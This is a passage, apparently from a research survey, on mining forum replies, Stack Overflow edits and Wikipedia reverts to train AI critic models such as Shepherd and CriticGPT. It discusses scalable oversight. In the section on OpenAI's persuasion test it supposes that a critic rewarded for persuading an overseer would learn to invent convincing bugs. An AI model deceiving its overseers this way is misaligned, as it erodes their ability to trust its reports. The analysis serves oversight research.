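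In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) got similar results when they asked three open models directly which comment was more persuasive, with accuracy ranging from 57% to 65%. They then had the models rate both comments on eight qualities, including how interesting, shareable and truthful they seemed, and trained a classifier on the ratings. This raised accuracy to about 73% with two of the models and 82% with Gemma 2, which had done worst when asked directly.

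The 82% needs checking before anyone relies on it. Each prompt contained both the winning and the losing comment, and Hoang and colleagues don't report shuffling the order of the two. If the winner always came first, and the models rated first and second comments differently, the classifier could have learned from the comments' positions instead of their arguments. Labruna and colleagues' trouble with the second message shows that models respond to order.

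An older score is also probably inflated. Zeng and colleagues reached 75.1% with a neural network that tracked how topics and debating style changed over an exchange. They used the same source threads as Tan and colleagues but different pairs, matching each winning exchange with every sufficiently similar losing one in its thread. One winner could therefore appear in many of the 12,879 pairs. If the random split put some of those pairs in the training data and others in the test data, the network would have been tested on some winners it was trained on.

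Freeborn and colleagues set a harder task, closer to what an overseer would face. They cut off discussions partway through and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 how likely it was that a delta would follow. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

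The larger model scored 0.312 and the smaller one 0.282, so both did worse than answering 50% every time. Rescaling the forecasts with a small amount of data improved the scores to 0.238 and 0.236. That was still slightly worse than the researchers' reference forecast, which ignored the discussion and gave the average rate, so these two models couldn't tell from half an argument whether it would succeed.

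The language models in all of these tests may have been trained on the discussions, deltas included, because the threads date from 2013 to 2015 and the dataset has been public since 2016. Labruna and colleagues addressed this by running their method on two other datasets, where it also beat simpler prompts. They say one of those came out after the models' training data ended, though the other dates from 2019. This is evidence that the method works on unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show whether the models had memorised the 807 pairs.

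Memorised answers should raise scores, though, and the scores Labruna and colleagues report are low. If the outcomes were in the training data, the models apparently memorised few of them. A cleaner test would use threads written after a model's training ended.

### What a critic would learn from the winners

Fine-tuning a model on delta-winning comments, as researchers in Zurich have done, teaches it whatever those comments have in common. Several recent studies have tried to identify these shared features.

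Freeborn and colleagues used a language model to label replies with ten kinds of strategy, then measured how each strategy related to winning a delta. In their best model, a positive number means that the strategy was associated with winning a delta.

| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding points and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | No clear effect |
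| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

Pointing out flaws, a critic's main job, falls under "challenging assumptions and arguments", which was associated with failed rebuttals. The category also includes dismissing arguments and questioning authority, so rudeness may explain the association. A language model did most of the labelling with little human checking, and Freeborn and colleagues warn that it may have applied the "logical reasoning" label to replies that only mentioned evidence. They argue that conceding a small point first makes the poster more willing to consider the evidence that follows. If so, a critic could learn something useful about manners from these comments, but it could also learn to soften or leave out the objection, since the label would reward that too.

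Comments that resemble stories are also more likely to earn a delta. Nabhani and colleagues trained a model to rate how much a comment resembled a story and applied it to 963,253 comments from Tan and colleagues' data. An increase of one standard deviation in the rating was associated with 57% higher odds of a delta, after controlling for length and for differences between commenters and between posters. Longer comments also won more often. Two earlier studies found weaker links between stories and deltas, using a cruder yes-or-no definition of a story, and Nabhani and colleagues' own annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as one. The result is still plausible, since "My cousin spent two days in hospital after eating leftover rice" is more gripping than a sentence about toxins. A language model has no personal experiences to recount, so a critic that learned this habit would have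 to invent them.

Truthfulness was consistently among the least useful of the eight qualities that Hoang and colleagues' classifiers used to predict deltas, well behind whether a comment seemed interesting or shareable. The researchers suggest that comments on the forum may not vary much in accuracy, which would give the classifiers little to use. The ratings also reflect how accurate a comment looked to a language model, not whether anyone had checked it. Even so, the finding counts against using deltas to pick out true comments, because truthfulness ratings should have helped more to predict a label that closely tracked truth.

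### OpenAI's persuasion test

OpenAI used ChangeMyView for a different purpose, to find out whether its models were becoming dangerously persuasive. It describes the method in its December 2024 report on o1. Staff collected posts from the forum and persuasive replies written by people, then had the models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one reply, from a person or a model, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these ratings.

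OpenAI reported the results as a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model is rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. A five-point scale must produce many ties, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted them.

GPT-4o, o1, the earlier o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI defined "clear superhuman performance" as above the 95th percentile and rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion. In early 2025 it reported the same range for its next small reasoning model, o3-mini. Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* quotes that passage. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

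The evaluators were third parties, not the original posters, and they judged how persuasive a reply looked without having to change their own minds. Their judgments are less direct evidence of a changed view than a delta is. The test's one advantage over deltas is that every reply was read, whereas the tenth challenger's reply on the forum may not be.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still runs the test. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave another model, GPT-4.5, a medium rating for persuasion. Its precautions included safety training on political persuasion and monitoring for influence campaigns. Fortune (2025) reported that two months later OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which risks it tests for.

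A company training a critic on deltas would be rewarding persuasiveness, which OpenAI was watching as a risk. A good critic does have to be persuasive enough for people to act on its corrections. But a person overseeing an AI system is in much the same position as the original poster, because both read an objection to something they were inclined to accept and decide whether to give way. If training rewards the critic each time the overseer gives way, it rewards a convincing invented bug as much as a real one. OpenAI's evaluators rated persuasiveness alone, so their scores wouldn't distinguish a critic that finds real bugs from one that invents them either. A trainer who wanted to use deltas safely would have to check separately whether the winning comment was true, which is easy enough for the claim about the toxin in rice but not for the argument about shoes at the front door.

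## Corrections confirmed by an edit or a revert: Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and on Wikipedia, the text itself can change after someone objects, whereas a delta records only that someone changed their mind. Both sites keep earlier versions, so researchers can collect the flawed text, the objection and the repaired text together. An edit prompted by an objection is probably the strongest sign of a correction in organic data, because somebody thought the objection was worth acting on. But it is hard to tell which objection, if any, led to a given edit.

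### Matching comments to edits

On Stack Overflow, users answer programming questions and other users comment on the answers. The author can edit an answer later, and so can anyone with more than 2,000 reputation points, which users earn by contributing. The site doesn't link an edit to the comment that prompted it.

*RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) gives a good example of a comment and edit pair worth mining. A 2011 answer about analysing Python code relied on a module called "compiler". In December 2018 a commenter pointed out that the module was obsolete in Python 3 and recommended a function called ast.parse. In September 2022 an edit made that replacement. To match the comment to the edit, a program checks first that the edit came later, and then that it added or removed something the comment named, here ast.parse. If the next edit had only fixed the indentation, the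 program would discard the pair.

The gap of nearly four years shows why timing isn't enough. *SOTorrent* (2018), which introduced the dataset of edit histories that most of this research uses, examined 50 posts with a comment and an edit within ten minutes of each other. In 14 of the 25 cases where the comment came first, it was a clarifying question. A short window therefore catches many questions, and a longer one lets in more unrelated edits.

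Soni and Nadi (2019), in *Analyzing Comment-induced Updates on Stack Overflow*, used three rules. The first matched code in a comment that a later edit added or removed, the second matched phrases requesting an edit when none followed, and the third matched questions about the code. The first rule produced the most matches. Most mistakes came from judging whether a comment that nobody acted on had warranted an edit, since the program had no edit to compare it with. Soni and Nadi found that many answers stayed the same even when a comment warranted an update. Shanto and colleagues reported that about 5% of comments led to an edit.

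Tang and Nadi (2020), in *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to Recommend Code Maintenance Changes*, therefore kept only the code rule. Their program lists the code terms in each comment. It then goes through the later edits in order, compares the code before and after each one, and lists the terms that appear in only one version. If one of these is more than 90% similar to a term in the comment, which allows for typos, the program records a match and moves on to the next comment. The commenter and the editor must be different people, because someone who comments and then edits may have already planned the edit.

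The program found 248,399 pairs across five programming topics. Tang and Nadi checked 1,910 of them by hand and confirmed 78%. They also spent about 26 hours reading every comment and edit on 100 answers to see what the program missed. On those answers, the program found only 32% of the real pairs.

### How accurate the matching is

*Towards Better Answers* applied a stricter test, under which a pair was valid only if the edit did everything the comment asked and nothing else. When the researchers relabelled 382 of Tang and Nadi's Java pairs by this test, 56% passed. In one that failed, the comment recommended replacing one setting with another, but the edit only removed the old setting. That pair would be bad training data for a program that writes edits, which is what the researchers wanted to build. It might be fine for training a critic, because the comment may still have identified a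 real problem.

The researchers then simplified how they collected pairs, matching each comment with the next edit to the answer's code, whatever it changed, and filtered the results more carefully. They labelled 5,000 of the pairs and found only 1,356 (27%) valid. Each annotator took about two minutes or less to label a pair, compared with the fifty minutes McAleese and colleagues' contractors needed to write a critique. The researchers used 4,000 of the labelled pairs to fine-tune Code Llama, a language model for programming, to recognise valid ones. Shanto and colleagues later got similar results without fine-tuning by showing GPT-4o three similar labelled pairs before it judged a new one, then having it check its verdict against a list of rules.

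The scores below are all for the same 500 Java pairs.

| Method | Precision | Share of valid pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every comment and the next edit | 25% | 100% |
| Tang and Nadi's code terms | 57% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 56% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned Code Llama | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-4o with examples and rules | 81% | 74% |

Language models clearly do this better than term matching does, and newer ones would probably do better still. But the fine-tuned model's precision was 81%, so about 15,000 of the 78,317 pairs it selected from the full collection are probably invalid.

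Precision also depends on how common valid pairs are. Shanto and colleagues labelled 1,000 pairs from Python answers and found 143 valid ones. They tested their method on all 143 but on only 429 of the 857 invalid pairs, to keep the proportions close to the Java data. Precision was 79%. With all the invalid pairs and the same error rate, it would have been about 65%.

### Good comments without edits, and edits without good comments

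Most correct criticisms of an answer don't lead to an edit. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) describes earlier research on 1,221 comments, about half of which asked for an update. Users addressed 55.3% of these requests within a day, but 36.5% were still unaddressed after a year. The share addressed is much higher than 5%, partly because it covers only comments that asked for an update and counts a request as addressed if someone posted a clarifying comment, even if the answer didn't change.

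Some authors agree with a comment but don't edit their answers. *Towards Better Answers* quotes one who, when told that an answer was obsolete, invited the commenter to update it and added, "I honestly would, but I don't have the time." A filter that requires an edit would miss this concession.

The same researchers provide some evidence that ignored comments are often right. They trained a second model to write edits in response to comments, used it on 50 comments that nobody had addressed, and submitted the edits to Stack Overflow. The site's reviewers accepted 21. Some of the other 29 comments may also have been right, since the model could have written a bad edit in response to a good comment.

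An answer that nobody has edited may still be flawed. One answer about sorting data in Java, with over 1,000 votes, used a poor choice of list for more than eight years before anyone changed it.

The opposite error is an edit that follows a bad comment. An author may change an answer to appease a persistent commenter, or believe a confident objection that is wrong. None of these studies measured how often that happens. Their annotators mainly judged whether the comment led to the edit, so the 81% in the table is the precision of the matching, not the share of comments that were right. Tang and Nadi mention one answer where commenters complained that both the original and the edited version were wrong.

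The closest evidence concerns a different motive, earning the badges that Stack Overflow gives users for making many edits. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* cites research on about 2.4 million answers, which found that people edited much more on the days they earned badges, and that other users were more likely to undo those edits. People clearly edit for reasons other than accuracy. Requiring an edit to survive for some time would filter out some of these edits, but only on answers that people still read.

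Code has an advantage here because a miner can often run both versions. Tang and Nadi also checked 15 of their pairs by submitting them as proposed changes to public software projects, whose maintainers accepted 10. The sample is small and the researchers chose which pairs to submit, but the maintainers had no stake in the original threads and thought most of the changes were improvements.

Tang and Nadi judged only 27% of their confirmed comment-edit pairs useful for tools that recommend code changes. Some edits added new code instead of fixing existing code, and some comments made no sense without the original question. A critic could use more of the pairs, since its input would normally include the question.

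### Reverts and raw revisions on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so people often correct them without commenting first. Editors can explain a change in a short note called an edit summary, or discuss it on the article's talk page. They can also revert an edit, restoring the earlier version. A revert is a quick rebuttal that shows someone mining the data which text an editor rejected and which they preferred.

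A revert doesn't show who was right. *I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) reproduces part of a dispute over the Wikipedia article on climate change denial. One editor had changed the opening so that it described people "said to be" downplaying global warming. Another editor reverted this, writing that "two lots of infuding are not needed". The first editor asked what "infuding" meant and defended the change. The second admitted having no idea what word they had meant, but still defended the revert. Anyone who used the revert as a label would side with the second editor only because that editor acted last.

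Vandalism is an easier case, because few people would defend the rejected text. But most Wikipedia edits are neither vandalism nor corrections of clear errors. Lichtarge, Alberti and colleagues found this in *Weakly Supervised Grammatical Error Correction using Iterative Decoding* (2018), when they tried to train a model to correct grammar using the site's edit history. They collected 170 million sentences' worth of before-and-after text with very little filtering. A few edits fixed mistakes, such as changing "evry" to "very", but the researchers say the vast majority weren't grammatical corrections. Many added facts, cut words or rephrased sentences that were already correct.

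The model they trained learned those habits. It shortened "which is RFID for short" to "(RFID)", which is good editing but not a grammar fix. It also made few changes at a time, as Wikipedia editors do. On a standard test it found only 7% of the errors in one pass. Running it repeatedly on its own output raised this to 30%, with a small loss of precision.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1.9 million sentences from Lang-8, a site where people correct language learners' writing. Its test score, which weights precision more heavily than the share of errors found, rose from 48.2 to 54.9 out of 100. The larger dataset helped, but the model needed examples of actual grammar corrections to learn which changes to make. A critic trained on unfiltered revisions would probably also treat every sentence it could rephrase as a mistake.

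### Which disputes end well

Talk pages contain the reasons people give, which raw revisions leave out. De Kock and Vlachos collected 7,425 disputes from these pages. They searched the edit history for tags warning readers that an article's accuracy or neutrality was disputed. For each tag, they found the talk-page conversation closest in time that involved the person who added it. They read 100 of these conversations and found that 88 were real disagreements.

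The researchers wanted to know which disputes were constructive. Editors who can't agree can ask a volunteer to mediate, and the researchers treated this as a sign that the discussion had failed. They found 201 disputes that went to mediation and counted all the others as constructive, even if the participants had just given up or never heard of mediation. When the researchers judged 35 disputes themselves, they agreed with the label in 25. The labels are accurate enough for finding patterns across disputes, but not for relying on the label of any one dispute.

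The patterns mostly concern manners. After matching disputes by length, De Kock and Vlachos found that frequent use of "you" was the feature most strongly associated with mediation, and that "I" was also associated with it. Hedging, deference and confidently taking up another person's idea were associated with disputes that stayed out of mediation. Hedging was also more common in comments that won deltas, so it seems to help in both settings. Scores for toxic language predicted mediation little better than guessing. The researchers suggest that some comments that look rude out of context, such as a challenge to someone's credentials, can help settle a dispute.

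Their best model scored 0.40 at predicting mediation, where guessing scored 0.12 and a perfect model would score 1. Without the edit summaries, it scored 0.37. The best model misjudged some disputes that appeared to be over until another edit restarted the argument. Someone mining these threads who stopped reading at the apparent agreement would record a concession that didn't last.

These conversations could help train a model to concede by giving it examples of people compromising without giving in completely. They are less useful for training a critic to be accurate, because two editors can politely agree on a false sentence. More recent work has focused on helping the editors themselves. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes interviews with 14 Wikipedia contributors about how they make sense of disputes, and a prototype that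 displays a discussion alongside tools for following it.

### "Fixed that for you"

Reddit users sometimes rewrite another person's comment and add "FTFY", short for "fixed that for you". The reply contains the replacement text, but the original poster hasn't accepted it, and the rewrite usually gives no reason for the change.

Hidey and McKeown (2019), in *Fixed That for You*, collected 2.2 million of these replies with the comments they answered. In a labelled sample of 1,993, they found the following:

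| What the reply did | Share |
|---|---|
| Made a contrasting claim | 51.4% |
| Made a joke | 23.0% |
| Corrected a typo or grammatical error | 21.2% |
| Something else | 4.4% |

Only about a fifth were ordinary corrections, and these were about spelling and grammar. The jokes included changing "piques" to "pyques" in a comment about Python. The contrasting claims also included sarcastic jokes, such as changing "Ted Cruz for president" to "Zodiac killer for president". In a more serious example, someone replaced a call for universal healthcare with a call for deregulation. This showed that they disagreed, but they didn't explain what was wrong with the original.

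Hidey and McKeown wanted contrasting claims, so the data suited them reasonably well. They trained a classifier with 74% precision to find more, and used the results to train a model to rewrite claims from another point of view. Anyone looking for critiques would have to discard most of this data, because the phrase "fixed that for you" doesn't reliably show that anything needed fixing.

### Training models on edits

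Researchers have also used these traces at a much larger scale, where checking each pair isn't practical. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained preference models, which give higher scores to texts that people prefer. Developers use these scores to train chat models. Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers first trained the preference models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow), Reddit and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on smaller datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics.

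The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that other users had quickly reverted as suspected vandalism. Using these edits avoids most disputes over which version was right, but it also makes the task easy. A model can learn to prefer an article to its vandalized version without learning to tell a true sentence from a plausible false one, as a critic must.

With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra training significantly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but smaller models didn't benefit. With 5,000 pairs the gain was smaller. Teaching the model that one text was good and the other bad worked better than teaching it a ranking, by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 with 5,000. The researchers think that learning a detailed ranking from one site makes it harder for the model to learn a different one. None of their tests involved writing or judging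 critiques, so these gains may not carry over to those tasks.

In *PEER* ("plan, edit, explain, repeat"), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia to teach a model the process of editing. The model reads a passage and some relevant documents, writes a short plan such as "fix grammar errors", then carries it out. Edit summaries served as both the plans and the explanations. Schick and colleagues removed edits by bots, edits that affected more than two paragraphs, and reverted edits, which Askell and colleagues used as examples of bad text.

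Many edit summaries were missing or unhelpful, so the researchers trained a second model to write explanations of edits. For each edit, they generated several explanations and kept the one that led the main model to assign the real edit the highest probability. They also trained a third model to undo edits, which let them create artificial edit histories for texts from other sites. They report that PEER clearly outperformed other systems on a range of editing tasks.

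The explanation model is the part closest to a critic. Most edits have no useful comment, and the model can supply one by writing the objection that the edit seems to answer. But the selection method rewards explanations for matching the edit, so a bad edit gets a convincing explanation too. The model also sees the corrected text, which a critic doesn't have when looking for the problem.

Later work on Stack Overflow has put more effort into the quality of the pairs. *Towards Better Answers* selected pairs more strictly, and a model trained on them wrote significantly better edits than the same model trained on Tang and Nadi's pairs. The model still needed a person's comment identifying the problem. Shepherd, the critic model trained partly on forum replies, learned to write such comments itself, and later edits helped determine which comments it was trained on.

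## Shepherd, a critic model trained on forum replies

Shepherd is the most direct test of whether forum replies can teach a language model to criticise. Wang and colleagues built it at Meta in 2023 to read a question and an answer and write a critique. They trained it on replies from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on data from paid annotators. They chose the replies by their wording, their votes and whether the answer changed afterwards.

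### How threads became training examples

The researchers took English-language threads from Stack Exchange's 173 communities and from 16 forums in Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. They left out most of Reddit because many of its forums exist for entertainment, and many posts share news or jokes instead of asking questions. The 16 they chose are mostly question-and-answer forums, such as AskHistorians, AskCulinary, AskDocs and explainlikeimfive.

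The post became the question, each comment directly beneath it became an answer, and each reply to one of those comments became a possible critique. If someone on AskCulinary asked about rice left out overnight, advice to reheat it would be an answer, and a reply warning about toxins would be a critique. Each answer and reply also has a score, equal to its upvotes minus its downvotes.

Good questions and answers were easy to find, but many of the replies weren't critiques. Wang and colleagues wanted two kinds of critique and set different rules for each.

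| | Answer mostly right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the reply should do | Suggest an improvement | Point out the error |
| Some of the phrases they searched for | "agree", "indeed", "you're right", "not wrong" | "wrong", "incorrect", "disagree", "beg to differ" |
| Score of the answer | At least 10 | Lower than the reply's |
| Score of the reply | At least 2 | More than 2 |

As printed, the rule for mostly right answers removes an example only if both scores are too low. But the researchers say they wanted both popular answers and replies with some support, so the table is based on the assumption that one low score was enough to remove an example.

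The phrase lists are crude. "I do not agree" contains a phrase from each list, and so does "you're not wrong". The toxin reply contains none of the phrases, because someone who explains an error doesn't always announce it first. The list for mostly right answers would also catch plain agreement such as "You're right, thanks", which suggests no improvement.

The researchers also collected replies that came before an edit to the answer, which might keep the toxin reply in the data. They don't describe checking whether the edit was related to the reply. Matching this loosely gave mostly wrong pairs on Stack Overflow, so this method probably collected many unrelated replies.

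The score rules are meant to filter out replies that wrongly challenge a true statement. Votes are an imperfect check, partly because people tend to follow earlier votes. For wrong answers, the reply had to outscore the answer, so these examples come from threads where readers had already noticed a problem. The Java answer with over 1,000 votes and a poor choice of list could have entered the data only if a comment criticising it had even more votes. An overseer most needs a critic for popular mistakes like this, and the rule excludes nearly all of them.

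The researchers kept only the highest-scoring critique from each post. They removed examples containing links, images or videos because Shepherd handles only text. They also removed replies that asked further questions about the original post. Dropping links does as much harm here as it did in *DEBAGREEMENT*, because the critic is trained on replies in which people say that an answer is wrong but never link to the evidence.

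The last filter was for offensive language, and its printed description can't be right. Wang and colleagues write that they removed comments with a profanity score lower than 0.8. They used an open-source library called alt-profanity-check. According to its page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, the score is the probability that a text is offensive. A harmless example sentence on that page scores 0.09, so the printed rule would delete polite comments and keep abusive ones.

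This is probably a misprint for "higher than 0.8", because the Shepherd critiques printed in the paper are polite, and a model trained mostly on abuse would be unlikely to write that way. Even the corrected rule would be lenient, since "Go to hell, you scum", another of the library's examples, scores 0.76 and would pass.

### "You are obviously wrong"

Wang and colleagues print one of their Stack Overflow examples in full. A user asks whether Internet Explorer will support "border-radius", a web design property that rounds the corners of boxes. The answerer says that Microsoft hasn't planned it for version 8 and has announced nothing beyond that, and mentions a rumour that version 8 will be the last for Windows XP.

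The critique begins, "You are obviously wrong, because IE9 is supposed to support CSS3 too" (CSS3 is the set of web standards that includes rounded corners). The commenter then says they can't see Internet Explorer dying and ends with "Someone pls kill IE."

The commenter was right about version 9. In November 2009, Microsoft's *An Early Look At IE9 for Developers* showed it drawing rounded corners, and Microsoft's *The CSS Corner* confirms that the first preview in 2010 supported border-radius. But the answer discusses version 8 as if Microsoft were still planning it, so it probably dates from before any of this was public. If so, it was right at the time. The comment is a useful update to the answer but is wrong to call it a mistake.

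The remark about Internet Explorer dying looks like a misreading. The rumour was that version 8 would be the last to run on Windows XP, not the last version of the browser. The rumour turned out to be true, since the headline of Engadget's *Microsoft shows off Internet Explorer 9* (2010) reports that version 9 wouldn't run on XP.

This example passed the filters because it contains the word "wrong" and no links. If the researchers applied their score rule as described, the comment also outscored the answer. Readers who arrived after Microsoft announced version 9 would have had good reason to prefer the comment, and some may have upvoted it for the joke.

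The training example contains only the question, the answer and the critique, with no dates, so a model can't learn from it that the answer went out of date. It can only learn to respond "You are obviously wrong" to an answer that was probably correct. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their data, though one example proves little about thousands of others. They don't report checking what share of the mined critiques were right.

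Tone also matters for oversight because a reader short of time may accept a critique just because it sounds certain, and "obviously" expresses certainty without adding evidence. Wang and colleagues found the forum data more informative and diverse than the paid data, but also more informal. Shepherd doesn't seem to have learned the forums' rudeness, but a typical critique still sounds just as certain, opening with "The response provided is not accurate and should be revised".

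Shepherd reproduced at least one other forum habit when it wrote a critique as if it were the person who had asked the question. The question was a request for papers whose authors share the same full name, and the answer linked to searches for people called Frank Frank, John John and William William. Shepherd's critique included the line "I'm not sure if the answers to my questions are right" and went on to explain what "I" was looking for. People who ask questions on forums often reply to the answers, and the filters had no rule to separate their replies from other readers' critiques. Even so, Shepherd's critique was the only one in the comparison to point out that the answer didn't address what was asked.

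### The paid critiques

The other part of the data came from expert reviewers at a translation and data company. They critiqued some news summaries and answers to questions from existing datasets, including arithmetic, logic and common sense. Language models had written many of the answers, and the reviewers saw a correct answer alongside each one. Their instructions were to say where the error was, why it was wrong and how to fix it. They also had to write a critique when an answer contained no error.

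The researchers kept 1,317 examples after removing those that were too complex or had a faulty reference answer. In one, the question is how to make modelling clay with cornstarch and baking soda, and the answer recommends "baking power". Without calling anyone obviously wrong, the reviewer guesses that "baking power" was a typo for baking powder and points out that the recipe needs baking soda.

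The reviewer had a much easier job than someone on a forum, because the reviewer could see the correct answer. That makes the critique more likely to be accurate, but it limits the method to questions that already have a known answer.

### Training and results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 examples. Roughly a sixth of these were the paid critiques, and the other 6,700 or so came from forums. Training ran for 3,000 steps of 64 examples each, or about 24 passes through the dataset. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 50 steps, chose the best three by reading each copy's critiques of 20 answers, and used GPT-4 to select the final model from those three.

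The evaluation used 300 questions from six public datasets and 52 from Reddit. Human raters compared Shepherd's critiques with those from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and from SelFee, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. SelFee's developers trained it on 178,000 examples obtained from ChatGPT. The table shows how often the raters preferred Shepherd's critiques. Ties seem to count as half a win, because some of the percentages would otherwise be impossible.

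| Type of question | Shepherd against SelFee | Shepherd against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a chatbot (AlpacaFarm) | 55% | 38% |
| Common sense | 62% | 39% |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 53% | 43% |
| Elementary science (OBQA) | 52% | 49% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 68% | 52% |
| Open-ended questions (FairEval) | 59% | 59% |
| Reddit questions (CritiqueEval) | 68.3% | 66.3% |
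| All questions | 59.7% | 49.6% |

A tie with ChatGPT was impressive for a model of Shepherd's size in 2023, though both are far behind current models. But Shepherd's best result, 66.3%, was on the 52 Reddit questions, which resemble most of its training data. Without them, its average against ChatGPT falls to about 47%. Using recent Reddit posts was a good way to ensure that none of the models had seen the questions before, but Shepherd still had the advantage of having trained on similar threads. With so few questions, the 66.3% is also uncertain by about 13 points either way.

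Raters also scored each critique from 1 to 7. A 2 meant the critique called a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. A 4 meant it judged the answer correctly, and a 7 meant it also gave very useful advice. Most of ChatGPT's critiques scored 4. Shepherd got more 7s than ChatGPT, but also more 2s.

Wrong verdicts matter more for oversight than the overall tie suggests. Shepherd often gives better advice, so an overseer who already knows that an answer is flawed may prefer it. ChatGPT's critiques are blander but may be more useful for finding out whether an answer is flawed.

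A right verdict doesn't guarantee good reasons either. In one printed example, an answer says that frogs eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. The reference answer mentions only insects. Shepherd was the only model to label the answer inaccurate, but its suggested replacement makes the doubtful part worse by saying that some species "primarily eat plants, fruits, and vegetables".

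The ratings aren't fully reliable. For example, raters saw an answer that attributed the body odour of older people to a compound called nonenal, and a critique that changed this to nonanal. One study supports nonenal, but another found no nonenal and more nonanal, so a rater couldn't settle the question with a quick search.

GPT-4 was in some ways a worse judge than the human raters. It gave critiques by Alpaca, another small model, an average score of 4.69, which would mean that most of their verdicts were right, but the human raters' average was below 3 on every dataset. GPT-4 did better when choosing between two critiques, and it preferred Shepherd to ChatGPT slightly more often than people did.

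### Did the forum data help?

The results don't show how much the forum replies contributed. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Shepherd on all the forum data plus 100, 600 or 1,300 paid critiques. GPT-4 gave higher ratings to the versions trained on more paid critiques, even though the test used Reddit questions. But every version had the same forum data, so this experiment measures only the effect of adding paid critiques.

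The comparison with SelFee doesn't isolate the effect of the forum data either. Both models started from LLaMA-7B, and Shepherd did better with less than a twentieth as many examples. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their data was better. It probably was, but the improvement could have come from the forum replies, the paid critiques or both.

Comparing the full model with a version trained only on the 1,317 paid critiques would have helped to show whether the forum replies were useful despite their errors. Counting each version's wrong verdicts would also have been informative, because the forum replies may have improved Shepherd's advice while making its verdicts less accurate.

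### Bugs planted on purpose

Researchers developed several later critics without forum replies, using data that gave them more control over what counted as an error. McAleese and colleagues trained their code critic, CriticGPT, largely on bugs that contractors had planted in code written by ChatGPT. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least one time in three, which made the bugs harder to find.

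The contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on their own description. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. In tests on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

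This method solves the problem with the Internet Explorer example. The contractor knows the code has a bug because they planted it, so they can easily see whether a critique found it. But planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally.

The researchers also trained critics on rankings of critiques of code without planted bugs. These critics did much worse, although the researchers measured this only with automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because the contractors, who had no known bug to check the critiques against, disagreed with each other. Forum voters are in a similar position, and usually have less time and expertise.

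### Rewards for better revisions and correct verdicts

Another approach is to have the critic write its own critiques and reward the useful ones. *Critique-RL* and an earlier method, CTRL, do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The critic comments on a second model's answer to a question, and the second model then revises it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced CTRL, reports that one round of criticism raised the share of programming-contest problems solved from 7.88% to 11.76%.

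Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a problem with rewarding the critic only for the revision. They tried several rewards on maths problems, including these two:

| Answer before and after the critique | Reward for any correct revision | Extra reward for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |

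The first reward made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The second made it too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but didn't do enough to stop right ones from becoming wrong. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other.

Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only when its verdict on the original answer was correct. In the second, they rewarded it for a correct revision, with a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and penalised it for drifting too far from the first-stage model. On a set of competition maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter critic's verdicts from 67.6%, after ordinary fine-tuning on critiques, to 85.2%.

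This may explain Shepherd's wrong verdicts. Fine-tuning taught it to imitate critiques, and nothing in its training separately rewarded it for judging answers correctly. The edits that helped select its data are also a weaker signal than either reward in the table, because they don't show whether the new version was correct.

The method depends on checking answers automatically. This is easy for a maths problem with a known solution and fairly easy for a program with good tests, but much harder for a question about history or leftover rice.

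### Spreading a few human critiques further

EnGRICH, from October 2026, returns to human critiques but uses them as examples of what a good critique should cover. Li and colleagues use a language model to turn each human critique into a list of key points, then train a second model to write such lists for new questions. A third model checks whether a machine-written critique covers each point correctly, omits it, or gets it wrong.

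The critique's score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e), where m is the number of points it gets right, u the number it omits and e the number it gets wrong. If there are five key points, a critique that gets three right and omits the other two has a score of 6/8, or 0.75. If it gets those two wrong instead, its score is 6/10, or 0.6. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, which fits Cen and colleagues' results.

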